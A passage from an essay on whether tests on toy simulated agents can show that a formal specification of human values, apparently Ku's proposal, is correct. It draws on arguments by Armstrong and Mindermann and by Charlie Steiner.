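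Nine passes on easy tests would match one pass on the hard test only if the tests were independent. Tests on nine brains with the same basic design might all miss the same flaw, and then the last eight passes would add almost no evidence.

The bottom row shows why it is worth improving the approximations before looking for faults in the definition. If crude approximations make even a sound specification fail half the time, a failure hardly changes the odds that the specification is sound.

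An experimenter could estimate how often flawed specifications pass by making, say, 20 copies of one specification and putting a different fault in each. One copy might lack the coherence criterion, and another might reverse the sign of the utilities. If 16 of the copies passed, the test would be about as easy to pass as the one in the top row. Salari and Knupp's *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000) describes a related exercise in engineering that used blind tests to show which coding mistakes the method can and can't expose.

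None of these figures is the probability that the definition is right about people. To estimate that probability, we would have to compare definitions that are right about people with ones that are wrong. The definition based on the strongest drive and the one based on the agent's standards could both pass with all seven brains, so a pass would leave the odds between them unchanged.

### What are toy results worth?

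Ku thinks an exact definition is worth having even if nobody can compute it, because it specifies what a practical AI should approximate. Ku also describes the code as a scaffold in which someone who rejects one component could substitute another philosophical theory. Ku hopes such changes will be more like replacing Newtonian mechanics, which is still a good approximation, than like abandoning phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released.

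On this view, toy tests are useful because they show which component to replace. The lottery flaw supports Ku's case for precision, since a vaguer proposal would have given the reader less to object to. But precision doesn't make a definition correct, and an AI that closely approximated a wrong definition would reliably pursue the wrong values.

Armstrong and Mindermann would expect success to depend on assumptions that the data can't supply. They compare their result to David Hume's point that we can't conclude what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In a planted test, the experimenter supplies that premise by calling one part of the agent its utility function and another part its bias. A pass shows only that the specification's assumptions suit that agent, and they may not suit a person.

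Reading the brain as well as behaviour doesn't remove this problem, as the torn circuit showed. A toy test could still check whether a program applies a particular assumption consistently, but it couldn't justify that assumption.

A more radical objection is that a planted utility has no counterpart in a person. Charlie Steiner argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that values belong to a model of the person, that several acceptable models can fit the same physical brain, and that even knowing the brain's exact state might not single one out. If he is right, a test on an agent with a planted utility would leave out the hardest part of the problem, because it guarantees one right answer.

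Ku disagrees, holding that beliefs and desires are real because physical states count as beliefs and desires when they play the right role. This position is coherent, but it helps a specification only if the roles are definite enough to select one set of values. Steiner's objection is strongest where two good accounts assign the roles differently.

Steiner challenges anyone who favours a procedure for detecting values to explain how it models people, and then to compare it with reasonable alternatives. Simulated agents would be an easy place to start. An experimenter could run two specifications on a range of agents, from tidy planners with a single utility function to bundles of habits with none. If the two specifications agreed about the planners but diverged on messier agents, success on the planners would be a poor guide to how well either specification works on people. If either one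 confidently returned a single utility function for a bundle of habits, it might do the same for a person whose values were not that definite.
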